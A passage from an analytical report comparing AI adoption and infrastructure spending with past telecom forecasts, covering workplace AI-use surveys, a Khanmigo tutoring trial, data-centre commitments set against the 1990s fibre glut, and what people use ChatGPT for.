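| AI in their role, at least a few times a year (Gallup) | January to March 2026 | 50% |
| Generative AI for their job (Bick and colleagues) | April to June 2026 | 45% |
| AI for work, at least monthly (Lazer and colleagues) | June to August 2026 | 45% |
| Generative AI for work in the past week (The FRED Blog) | April to June 2026 | 39% |
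| Chatbots for tasks at work (Pew Research Center) | February 2026 | 38% |
| AI in their role, a few times a week or more (Gallup) | January to March 2026 | 28% |
| AI in their role, daily (Gallup) | January to March 2026 | 13% |

Most of these figures fit together, since stricter definitions give lower numbers, but two estimates of weekly use conflict. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reported in October that 28 percent of employees use AI at least weekly, according to a study by Gallup and two partners. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, the share of workers who said they had used generative AI in the past week was 11 points higher. The two surveys reach people in different ways, and Bick and colleagues leave out workers over 64, who may use AI less. A forecast of weekly use that matched one survey could miss the other by 40 percent.

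Many people who say they use AI at work do so rarely. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) counts people as users if they reported using AI for any of 11 work tasks. Of these users, 24 percent had used it every day in the past week and 30 percent had not used it that week.

Adoption looks lowest when measured as a share of work hours. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, workers used generative AI during 4.1 percent of work hours in the third quarter of 2024 and about 6.3 percent by the second quarter of 2026. The time they said it saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent of hours. Dividing the 6.3 percent by the 39 percent of workers who had used it in the past week gives about 16 percent of each user's working time, or more than six hours in a 40-hour week. The same calculation for 2024 gives between 14 and 15 percent. About three-quarters of the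 growth in hours therefore came from new users, and a quarter from more time spent per user.

The time saved is concentrated in a small group. Lazer and colleagues found that 9 percent of workers say AI saves them eight or more hours a week, and that these workers account for more than half of all the hours saved. The survey covered more than 20,000 workers, but they were online volunteers, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes a similar pattern across occupations. More than 80 percent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 percent have at least half.

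Workers in the euro area report similar levels. The Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) describes a European Central Bank survey in 11 countries in which the share using AI on the job rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 41 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in 2026. In August 2026, 44 percent used it at least weekly and about 18 percent daily, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*.

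### Forecasts by experts, consultants, firms and workers

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts on LEAP, a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. One question asked what share of American work hours would involve generative AI, as measured by the survey of Bick and colleagues or a similar one. A prediction-market page, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, gives the panel's answers from before November 2025 as 4 percent in 2025, 8 percent in 2027 and 18 percent in 2030.

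Only the first forecast date has passed. The share was 5.7 percent in August 2025, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications and was quoting the survey. The experts' forecast of 4 percent was therefore about 30 percent too low. They made it after the year had begun, and 4 percent was roughly the level of late 2024, so they had in effect assumed no growth.

The forecast for 2027 looks reasonable. The share of hours has risen by about 1.25 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate it would reach about 8 percent by the end of 2027. It would reach only 12 percent by the end of 2030, short of the 18 percent forecast. If the share instead kept growing by about 28 percent a year, its average rate so far, it would reach 19 percent by then. The share rose by 1.6 points in the year to August 2025 and by only about 0.6 points in the next nine months, which favours the lower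 path. But the proportion of workers using AI kept climbing over those nine months, so the slowdown in hours may be survey noise.

In October 2023 the consulting firm Gartner made a bolder forecast, that more than 80 percent of enterprises would have used generative AI models or deployed applications based on them by 2026, up from under 5 percent. That is nearly four times the Census Bureau's figure, but only slightly above the executives' 69 percent. Gartner's clients are mostly large organisations, which favours comparing the forecast with the executives' figure. But both surveys count AI of every kind, so the shares for generative AI alone would be lower.

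Firms' forecasts of their own AI use have improved. TechInformed reports on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study that compared the AI use firms told the Census Bureau they expected with the use they reported six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent in six months, and it grew by 14 percent. The forecast share was therefore only about 10 percent too high, although firms had expected nearly twice the growth that occurred. By late 2025 their forecasts were almost exactly right.

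| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 100,000 ChatGPT users in its first week (OpenAI staff) | November 2022 | over 1 million | under 0.1 |
| Over 80% of enterprises by 2026 (Gartner) | October 2023 | 21% of US firms; 69% in the executives' survey | 3.8; 1.2 |
| 1 billion ChatGPT users within a year (OpenAI target) | December 2024 | 800 million a week in October 2025 | about 1.2 |
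| About 9% of US firms by mid-2025 (firms' own plans) | early 2025 | about 9% | 1.0 |
| 4% of US work hours in 2025 (LEAP experts) | 2025 | 5.7% in August | 0.7 |
| Over 20% of US firms by spring 2026 (firms' own plans) | late 2025 | just over 21% | about 1.0 |

The most accurate forecasts covered six months and came from the people who would decide whether to use the product. The French telephone authority also forecast its Minitel deliveries accurately because it was predicting its own decisions. The accuracy of these forecasts is little help in judging a forecast for 2030.

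Workers have been much worse at long-range forecasts than firms have been at short ones. The European Central Bank asked euro area workers what share of people in their own sector would use AI in five years. A Greek news report, iefimerida's *ΕΚΤ* (2026), gives an average answer of 34 percent in 2025 and 46 percent a year later. But 41 percent of the workers surveyed were already using AI on the job in 2025, and 52 percent were in 2026. On average, workers predicted less use in five years than there already was, probably because they had little idea how many of their colleagues used it. AT&T made a different mistake when it projected 900,000 mobile phone subscribers, because it failed to foresee growth that had not yet begun.

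Executives expect AI to change their firms more than it has so far. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives predicted that over the following three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent on average and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent instead.

### An AI tutor that students seldom used

Schools are a clear case of AI being deployed but not used much. Khan Academy, a non-profit that provides free online lessons, launched an AI tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. That year its founder, Sal Khan, predicted in a public talk that AI would probably bring the greatest improvement education had ever seen.

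In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested the tutor in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years, from 2024 to 2026. They randomly assigned groups of low-performing students to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during the schools' existing daily remedial mathematics sessions. They set the tutor to coach students without giving them the answers. The students had a device, a timetabled session and free access, so they faced none of the usual barriers to adoption.

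Nearly all the students tried the tutor at least once, according to LA School Report, but few used it often or talked to it about mathematics in any depth. Being assigned to the programme raised scores by 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, or 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. This small gain is about what Khan Academy's practice exercises produce without an AI tutor, so the trial provides no evidence that the AI part of the programme helped.

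In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers another figure from the study, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. That is a fair estimate of what the programme can do for students who take part. A school district deciding whether to buy it should expect the smaller gain, because it can't enrol only the students who will take part.

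Khan had already told the education news site Chalkbeat that the tutor was a "non-event" for most students. Oreopoulos told the same site that it was ready for any keen student who wanted a good tutor, but that most students did not use it that way. The setting may have made this worse, since these students were behind in mathematics and had not chosen the extra sessions. Results might differ for adults who look for a tutor themselves.

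LA School Report describes another trial, in which students were supposed to use a different AI tutor for two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and about five in another. If we treat the planned hour as a forecast, it was about 30 times too high in the first district and 12 times too high in the second. A count of students who had ever logged in would have shown almost none of this shortfall.

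## Building ahead of demand: optical fibre in the 1990s and AI data centres now

Companies have to order data centres, power and chips years before they know how much people will use AI. Telephone and internet carriers had the same problem with optical fibre in the late 1990s. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year, and several went bankrupt with most of their fibre idle. AI companies are building on a larger scale, but their suppliers still report more demand than they can meet, and the biggest spenders have large profits from other businesses.

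### The 100-day claim

The claim came from UUNET, then the largest internet carrier, which the telephone company WorldCom acquired in 1996. In 2010 the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, in *Historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, asked a mailing list of network operators what they remembered about it. His summary of the replies links it to Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist, and John Sidgmore, its chief executive. *Business Week* was still repeating a version of it in October 2000, as was Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the American telecommunications regulator, in a book that year. Odlyzko's slides, *Internet traffic growth*, point out that nobody had offered hard data to support it.

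The claim had been nearly true for a short time. Traffic on the main American internet routes rose from about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to about 1,500 at the end of 1996, doubling about every 110 days. Growth then slowed, but people kept quoting the old rate.

*The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) compared the capacity and traffic of the public internet, the voice network and companies' private lines. It concluded that internet traffic was roughly doubling each year, growing much faster than traffic on the other networks but far slower than the industry believed. Dorian Kim (2010), a network engineer who replied to Odlyzko's query, remembered large networks doubling every 9 to 14 months, with perhaps one burst of tenfold growth.

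If traffic doubled every 100 days, as claimed, it would double 3.65 times a year, growing by a factor of 2^3.65, or 12.55, annually. The table applies both rates to the four years from December 1996.

| | Growth per year | Growth over four years | Monthly traffic in December 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 100 days | 12.55 times | about 25,000 times | 37 million terabytes |
| Doubling every year | 2 times | 16 times | 24,000 terabytes |
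| Estimated actual traffic | about 2 times | 13 to 23 times | 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes |

As a four-year forecast, the claim would have been 1,000 to 2,000 times too high, a larger error than in any of the telecom forecasts for users or devices.

Simple arithmetic could have exposed the mistake. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, calculated that six years of such growth would have meant 500 million people each receiving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most people at the time had slow telephone modems and were online for about an hour a day. According to CAIDA, the error lasted because carriers would not release their traffic figures, so accurate data took about five years to appear.

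### The fibre glut

By widely quoted estimates, American carriers laid about 80 million miles of fibre between 1996 and 2001, counting every strand in each cable. About 3 percent of it was in use in 2002 and perhaps 15 percent in 2005. These shares make the waste look worse than it was, because digging the trench is the expensive part and a carrier sensibly lays many more strands than it needs at first. But several carriers had built along the same routes, each expecting to win much of the traffic.

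In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko date the crash to 2000, when investors realised that the capacity in place and under construction far exceeded the traffic. Williams Communications, XO and Global Crossing all filed for bankruptcy in the first half of 2002. WorldCom followed in July, though accounting fraud also contributed to its collapse.

Demand did arrive, but several years late. If 3 percent of the fibre was in use and traffic doubled every year, the rest would have filled in about five years. It took longer because better equipment let each strand carry more. Coffman and Odlyzko expected supply and demand to be roughly in balance within a few years. New owners bought the networks cheaply. Global Crossing owed about $12.4 billion when it went bankrupt, and a Singapore company took control of it for $250 million. Google began buying unused fibre in the mid-2000s. The low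 price of capacity helped later internet services but did not make up the losses of the lenders who had paid for it.

### What AI companies have promised to spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They now expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the full year, so their January forecast of about $640 billion was about an eighth too low. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

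Their commitments for later years are larger still. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), relays a Bloomberg count of more than $3 trillion in commitments by Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the software company Oracle. About $1.3 trillion is future rent and $1.9 trillion is other purchases. The total includes some consumer hardware and content licences, and some of the contracts run for decades.

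Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, depends on other companies for its computing. Its filing for a stock market listing disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a revised filing eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. Of that, $213.8 billion is not firm, because it is in arrangements that either depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals or allow termination, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026).

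Adding Anthropic's commitments to those of its suppliers would count many of the same data centres twice. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft for computing, and those companies have committed to buy the equipment that provides it. Both sets of commitments depend partly on spending by the same final customers.

### The revenue that would pay for it

Google expects its servers and network equipment to last about six years and its data centres 7 to 40 years. About 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to equipment. If the four companies' $730 billion for 2026 divides the same way, and buildings last 20 years, the companies would have to earn about $92 billion a year to recover that one year's spending, not counting electricity and staff. Spending a trillion dollars in 2027 would add about $126 billion a year. These figures somewhat overstate the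 cost of AI, because the total includes Amazon's spending outside its cloud division.

For comparison, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year. The four companies also earn money from AI through their own products and advertising, so the two developers' revenue does not have to cover the whole cost.

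Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for computing in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If the larger figure includes the smaller, about $381 billion falls in the last three and a quarter years, or $117 billion a year. Its revenue would have to rise to 1.7 times the third-quarter rate just to pay for that computing.

That seems modest for a company whose revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. But a short burst of very fast growth also misled the fibre companies. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing 14-fold each year, it would pass $6 trillion in 2028, about a fifth of the American economy, so growth has to slow sharply, as the company has told investors it expects. Whether its commitments are safe depends on how soon growth slows, and past growth is a poor guide to that.

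### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply on 5 November, two days after the American midterm elections. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, connects the fall to voters' support for limits on data centres. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) also cites worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. It reports a UBS estimate that pauses in data-centre construction could put at risk about 30 percent of the American capacity expected in 2028.

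The fibre crash came when investors saw there was too much capacity. Much of the worry on 5 November was that companies would not be able to build enough data centres. Such a shortfall hurts chip makers and builders but can make existing data centres more valuable.

The fall on 4 December had more to do with demand. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months and was nearly 20 percent below its internal target for the fourth quarter. The target was therefore about 1.2 times actual revenue, a small error compared with those in the telecom forecasts. It still matters to a company with large fixed costs, because a 20 percent shortfall in revenue can exceed its whole profit margin. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, also fell 7.8 percent that day, but because of a report that it would miss a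 deadline for filing its accounts.

### What a delay would cost

When demand comes late, the loss depends first on how long the equipment lasts. The table shows how much of a $100 investment would be left after a delay, assuming that fibre loses value evenly over 25 years, servers over six and data centre buildings over 20. The data centre figures assume Google's mix of servers and buildings.

| Delay in demand | Value left in fibre | Value left in an AI data centre |
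|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $92 | $75 |
| 4 years | $84 | $50 |
| 5 years | $80 | $37 |

A five-year delay, roughly what the fibre companies faced, would destroy about a fifth of the fibre's value and nearly two-thirds of the data centre's. The loss on chips could be greater, since newer ones do the same work more cheaply. The carriers could also put off much of the short-lived spending, because unused fibre needs no electronics at its ends. AI companies can do something similar by finishing a building and waiting to fill it with chips, but most of the money goes on the equipment. The annual spending on buildings reported in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* (Downing, 2026) is only a small fraction of the big companies' total.

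One advantage of chips' short lives is that a surplus disappears within a few years if companies stop buying, while surplus fibre can hold down prices for much longer.

The fibre carriers had borrowed heavily and had few other profits. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have paid for most of their building from their own income, although this is becoming harder. Over the past year they had $62 billion left after their investments, 70 percent less than the year before, and in the third quarter Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in.

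Some of the debt is also outside their accounts. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs mostly to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, and the project has raised about $27 billion in bonds, according to 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元"隐藏账单"* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal analysis. Meta will rent the site from 2029, initially for four years. If it doesn't stay for the full 20 years, it must make up any loss to the bondholders. Meta considers such a payment unlikely and so records no liability for it, but the company would bear much of the loss if demand for the site disappeared.

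Chip suppliers carry some of the risk as well. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describe a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that company's roughly $35 billion of debt. The companies most like the old carriers borrow to build and have little other business, such as CoreWeave, which rents out computing. On 5 November the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record.

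Another difference is that AI capacity is in use. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in the summer that the company could not meet demand even with $220 billion of investment this year, IT之家 reports in *数据中心四巨头未来数年将投入2.4万亿美元* (2026). Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

However, full data centres do not prove that final customers want that much AI. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing to develop future models and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, so about 80 percent of that spending was an investment in later sales. Some fibre carriers also relied on demand from within their industry, because they bought capacity from one another.

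The hours American workers spend using AI have grown by about 28 percent a year, while the four companies' spending has grown by 84 percent. These figures can be consistent, because an AI agent working alone for an hour uses far more computing than a person asking a chatbot questions. But they show that the building boom depends on people giving AI much more work, as well as on more people using it.

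Fibre could carry any kind of traffic, so services that nobody planned for in 1999 could use it. AI chips are less flexible. An owner can switch them from training models to running models, or from one developer's models to another's, but they are a costly way to run ordinary websites. Data centre buildings and their power connections are easier to reuse.

### Does the comparison hold?

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) makes the best recent argument for the comparison with fibre. Anthropic must pay much of its computing bill regardless of how much customers use its models, while many of those customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. It had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June, and its commitments by November were more than 80 times as large. Carriers that owed fixed interest on their fibre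 while the price of capacity fell were in a similar position.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, makes the best case against the comparison with fibre. He likens the current spending to the early years of Amazon's cloud business, which also needed heavy investment before it became very profitable. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 37 percent in the second quarter, and customers are waiting for capacity that has not been built. Jassy has an obvious interest in this view, but the revenue is real, and the carriers in 2000 had far less in proportion to their networks.

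Jassy's argument is stronger for Amazon than for the companies that buy from it. If demand came three years late, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would probably lose a great deal of money but survive. A developer with fixed bills and no other business might fail, and its suppliers would then bear part of the loss.

### Lock-in to contracts, power and models

Germany's Bildschirmtext was tied to a display standard, and France's Minitel to millions of installed terminals. In AI, the companies that provide it are the most locked in so far, because they have signed long contracts for sites, electricity and chips based on early guesses about demand.

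Sites with large power connections are scarce, so developers sign long contracts for them early. TeraWulf has leased about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky to a tenant for 20 years, with delivery due in 2027 and 2028. Three sets of servers could wear out in that time, and the tenant is betting that it will still need that much power there in the 2040s, whatever chips it uses by then. If it is wrong, another company can probably use the site, so a power contract is less risky than a stock of chips that costs the same.

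Short contracts avoid this problem but can leave the buyer without capacity. Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). That protects Anthropic if its customers leave, but SpaceX could also withdraw the capacity before Anthropic's longer-term supplies are ready. Computing bought at short notice is also expensive. Rijo (2026) attributes Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million to $5 billion of such purchases.

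AI customers are less tied to a provider than telecom customers were. A firm's software sends text to a model over the internet and gets text back, and the main providers' interfaces work in much the same way, so changing the connection can be a small job. Adapting everything the firm has built around the model is harder. The firm may have to rewrite instructions tuned to the old model, repeat its tests, get new security approvals and reconnect agents to its files and programs. This work grows as firms give AI longer tasks.

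There is little evidence on how often firms switch AI providers. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that paid according to use, and its contracts let many of them leave easily, but this does not show how often they do. OpenAI's revenue was flat after a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2. Customers may be comparing models and moving their spending, but they could equally be using less AI.

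Anthropic is now offering large customers lower prices if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. It would have little reason to give up revenue for these contracts if its customers were already locked in. A forecast of total AI use is therefore not enough for a company with Anthropic's commitments. Its customers could move to a rival even as total AI use grew. A data centre owner could then rent the same chips to that rival, but Anthropic would still owe much of the bill.

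## Which telecom lessons hold for AI

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a forecaster who knew only the telecom record would have expected about 2 percent of people to be using AI chatbots four years later. By March 2026, half of American adults had used an AI service in the previous week. The forecaster would have been much more accurate about the adoption of AI gadgets and about how little of firms' work AI would take over. Chatbots avoided the delays seen in telecom mainly because people could use them immediately, alone, and on equipment they already owned.

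### A forecast from the telecom record alone

The table gives the number of users each telecom service had about four years after launch, because the services' 16-year median delay does not show how many users to expect that early. The French figure assumes 2.2 users per terminal, the ratio in 1993.

| Service | Users after about four years | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Picturephone, US | a few sets | about 0% |
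| Newspaper companies' videotex, US | closed | 0% |
| Satellite phones, world | tens of thousands (Iridium) | about 0% |
| Prestel, Britain | 35,000 | 0.06% |
| Bildschirmtext, Germany | 96,000 | 0.2% |
| Mobile phones, US | 1.2 million | 0.5% |
| Minitel, France | about 5 million | 10% |

Between 40 and 70 percent of the telecom services failed to take off, so the forecaster would give chatbots about a 45 percent chance of success. Mobile phones and Minitel, which clearly took off, averaged about 5 percent of the population after four years, so expected chatbot use is 5 percent times 0.45, or a little over 2 percent. None of the seven services reached a quarter of people in four years. A common rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives chatbots a 1 in 9 chance, or 11 percent, of reaching that level in the same time.

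The actual figure of 50 percent is more than 20 times the forecast and five times Minitel's share. Some of the gap exists because most of the telecom figures count paying subscribers, while most chatbot users pay nothing, but adjusting for this would not close it.

Prestel, which sold mostly to businesses, is the best guide to adoption by firms. Nearly five years after launch it had about 28,000 business terminals, and Britain had well over a million firms, so fewer than 3 percent can have had one. Minitel eventually reached about 80 percent of French businesses, but only after many years. The forecaster would therefore have expected few firms to use AI by 2026, and most of those to use it lightly. But 21 percent of American firms reported using AI in the second quarter of 2026, although workers used generative AI for only about 6 percent of their hours.

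The telecom record suggests that most AI devices will fail and that fewer than 1 percent of people will own one after four years. In April 2024, the start-up Humane began selling a $699 pin that clipped to clothing and answered spoken questions. The Verge reported that August that Humane had hoped to ship 100,000 pins in the first year but had shipped about 10,000, and that returns were outpacing sales. HP bought most of Humane's assets in February 2025, and the pins stopped working that month. Humane overestimated shipments about tenfold, close to the telecom median of 12 times.

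Meta's smart glasses have done far better. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them, reported selling about 2 million pairs by early 2025 and more than 7 million during that year. If annual sales tripled in 2026, cumulative sales would reach about 30 million worldwide, less than half the number needed to equip a quarter of American adults. The glasses also work as sunglasses, a camera and headphones, so people have reasons to buy them even if they never talk to the AI.

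| | Forecast from the telecom record | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | about 2% of people; 11% chance of a quarter | 50% of American adults weekly by March 2026 | more than 20 times too low |
| AI inside firms | under 3% of firms, with light use | 21% of American firms, about 6% of work hours | too low on firms, right about light use |
| AI devices | most fail; under 1% of people own one | Humane's pin withdrawn; about 9 million Meta glasses sold by the end of 2025 | right so far |

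The exercise probably flatters the forecaster, because someone in 2022 might not have thought to treat the three separately.

### Why chatbots spread so fast

One telecom lesson that holds for AI is that adoption can depend on whether people already own the necessary equipment. A household that joined Prestel in 1981 spent about three-quarters of its first-year costs on equipment, while video calls spread once people owned screens and cameras for other reasons. The ITU estimates that 5.3 billion people were already online in 2022, and almost any of their devices could open ChatGPT. A forecaster who had asked when people would own the necessary equipment would have found that they already did, and would have removed most of the 16-year delay from the forecast.

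Owning a 3G phone was not enough to make video calls, partly because the other person needed a suitable phone too. A chatbot is useful to its first user, so it doesn't need a critical mass of users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use this point against a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Facebook or Instagram. They explain that social networks start slowly because they depend on other users. They add that the mobile game Pokémon Go and the social app Threads grew as fast as ChatGPT or faster at first, and that Threads was then "something of a dud".

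They also point out that ChatGPT apparently grew only from 100 million to 200 million users over the following year. That was a fair warning against extrapolating from the first two months, but growth then picked up. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), an OpenAI manager told the newsletter Big Technology that the service had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, up 200 million in two months.

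The free version of ChatGPT let people try it without deciding whether it was worth paying for. A free product does not guarantee wide use, though. Minitel terminals were also free, and only about 22 percent of French homes ended up with one. Free use also costs the provider more in AI, because OpenAI pays for computing every time someone asks a question, while the French telephone authority paid for each terminal once. OpenAI has begun to show advertising to users of its free and cheapest plans. If advertising and subscriptions don't cover the cost, the company may have to limit free use, and the number of users could fall.

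ChatGPT also improved after people started using it. A Minitel from 1983 still had the same small screen in 1990, but OpenAI can give every user a better model overnight. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the service more often and for more kinds of task over time. The company stands to benefit from that finding, but Bildschirmtext subscribers also made more calls each as the service grew.

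People get improvements fastest when they don't have to do anything to get them. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Use rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A forecaster who looked only at which models OpenAI had released would have overestimated how many people used them.

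### What still takes time inside firms

A person can start using a chatbot in a minute, but a firm that wants AI to handle insurance claims has to change the way many people work. The economic historian Paul David described a similar problem with electricity. American factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often required a new building. In 1899, seventeen years after Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power. They took roughly two more decades to reach half.

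The time AI saves a firm also depends on the other steps in the process. Suppose an insurer takes 20 days to settle a claim. Staff spend two of them reading documents and the other 18 waiting for a medical report, an inspection and a manager's approval. If AI reads the documents instantly, the customer still waits 18 days. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of drug development, where AI may speed up discovery but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

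AI also needs access to the firm's data, which often sits in several systems with different owners. Someone has to decide what the AI may read and change, and a mistake can expose customers' records. OpenAI sends its own engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on uses such as advice about pesticides, which suggests that firms cannot easily install the product themselves.

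Liability slows the riskier uses more than the routine ones. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor say malpractice claims, professional codes and medical device regulation restrain doctors. Survey data from 2023 and 2024 can't show how doctors use the models of 2026, but better models do not remove the legal restraints.

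Staff also need to learn when to trust the output, and checking it takes time. Suppose a report takes an employee 60 minutes and AI can draft one in 5. If checking takes 20 minutes and one draft in ten has to be rewritten from scratch, the average is 5 + 20 + 6, or 31 minutes. If checking takes 50 minutes because the employee has to trace every figure to its source, the average is 61 minutes and AI saves no time. A firm can therefore use AI for a task every day and gain very little.

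Firms probably cannot rely on staff to check AI answers out of habit. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of ChatGPT conversations that some 66,000 American adults shared with researchers, found that users asked for evidence in 0.22 percent of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36 percent. Some people may have checked elsewhere without mentioning it, and workers may take more care when a mistake could get them fired. But firms that need reliable checking will have to make it part of the job, which is another change to how people work.

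### What people use AI for

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview to learn from users' feedback, and later sold it largely as a tool for work. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of heavy chatbot users, contrasts ChatGPT, marketed for productivity, with Replika, an app sold mainly for companionship. The table comes from OpenAI's own classification of a million requests a month, reported in Rijo (2026), *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

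| Share of consumer ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and health | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance has been the largest topic of ChatGPT requests since March 2025. Even at work, Americans most often ask for help with decisions, which makes up about one in five work requests, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026).

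People may be using ChatGPT more for work even though the work share has fallen. ChatGPT had about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 and now has about six times as many. If each user sends as many requests as before, there are now 3.7 times as many work requests. The data also excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so some programming has probably moved to tools it doesn't cover.

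Estimates of how common AI companionship is depend on whether a study counts people or messages. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 82 percent had used AI to look up information, 68 percent had asked it for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI or AI made them lonelier.

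Older people use chatbots less for emotional support or advice. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) cites Pew Research Center findings that 10 percent of American adults use them for this purpose, compared with 20 percent of those under 30, and that 4 percent of adults use them for company.

Companionship makes up a much smaller share of use when measured by messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 percent of conversations. Gizmodo reported from the same study that people used ChatGPT as a therapist or friend in about 2 percent of messages. In the Rutgers data, 22 percent of conversations concerned health in a broad sense, and a fifth of those, or a little over 4 percent of all conversations, were about emotional support.

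People often start using a chatbot for something else and drift into companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) studied users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Among users who did not name companionship as their main use, 47 percent still described their chatbot in terms such as friend or companion. These users had chosen a service built for conversation, so the figure would be too high for ChatGPT. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of ChatGPT conversations, found that people mostly treated it as an assistant or adviser, and that the share treating it as a companion was rising slowly.

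Minitel and ChatGPT are both information services that people have used for conversation, a use their designers had not made central. But chat took up 19 percent of all Minitel time in 1988, four to ten times companionship's share on ChatGPT. Including dedicated companion apps, which the ChatGPT figures leave out, would narrow the gap.

Minitel chat also needed enough people online at the same time, while an AI companion is available to the first person who wants one. Planners in the 1980s could watch the number of users for signs that chat was about to grow. AI forecasters have to watch what people talk about, which companies publish less often than user numbers.

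On balance, AI developers misread demand less than the videotex companies did. They expected people to use AI to write, program and look things up, and large numbers do, but they underestimated how many would want advice about their own lives. That mistake has also mattered less to their income so far, because much of their revenue comes from businesses, which pay mainly for help with work.

### Can capable AI remove the delays itself?

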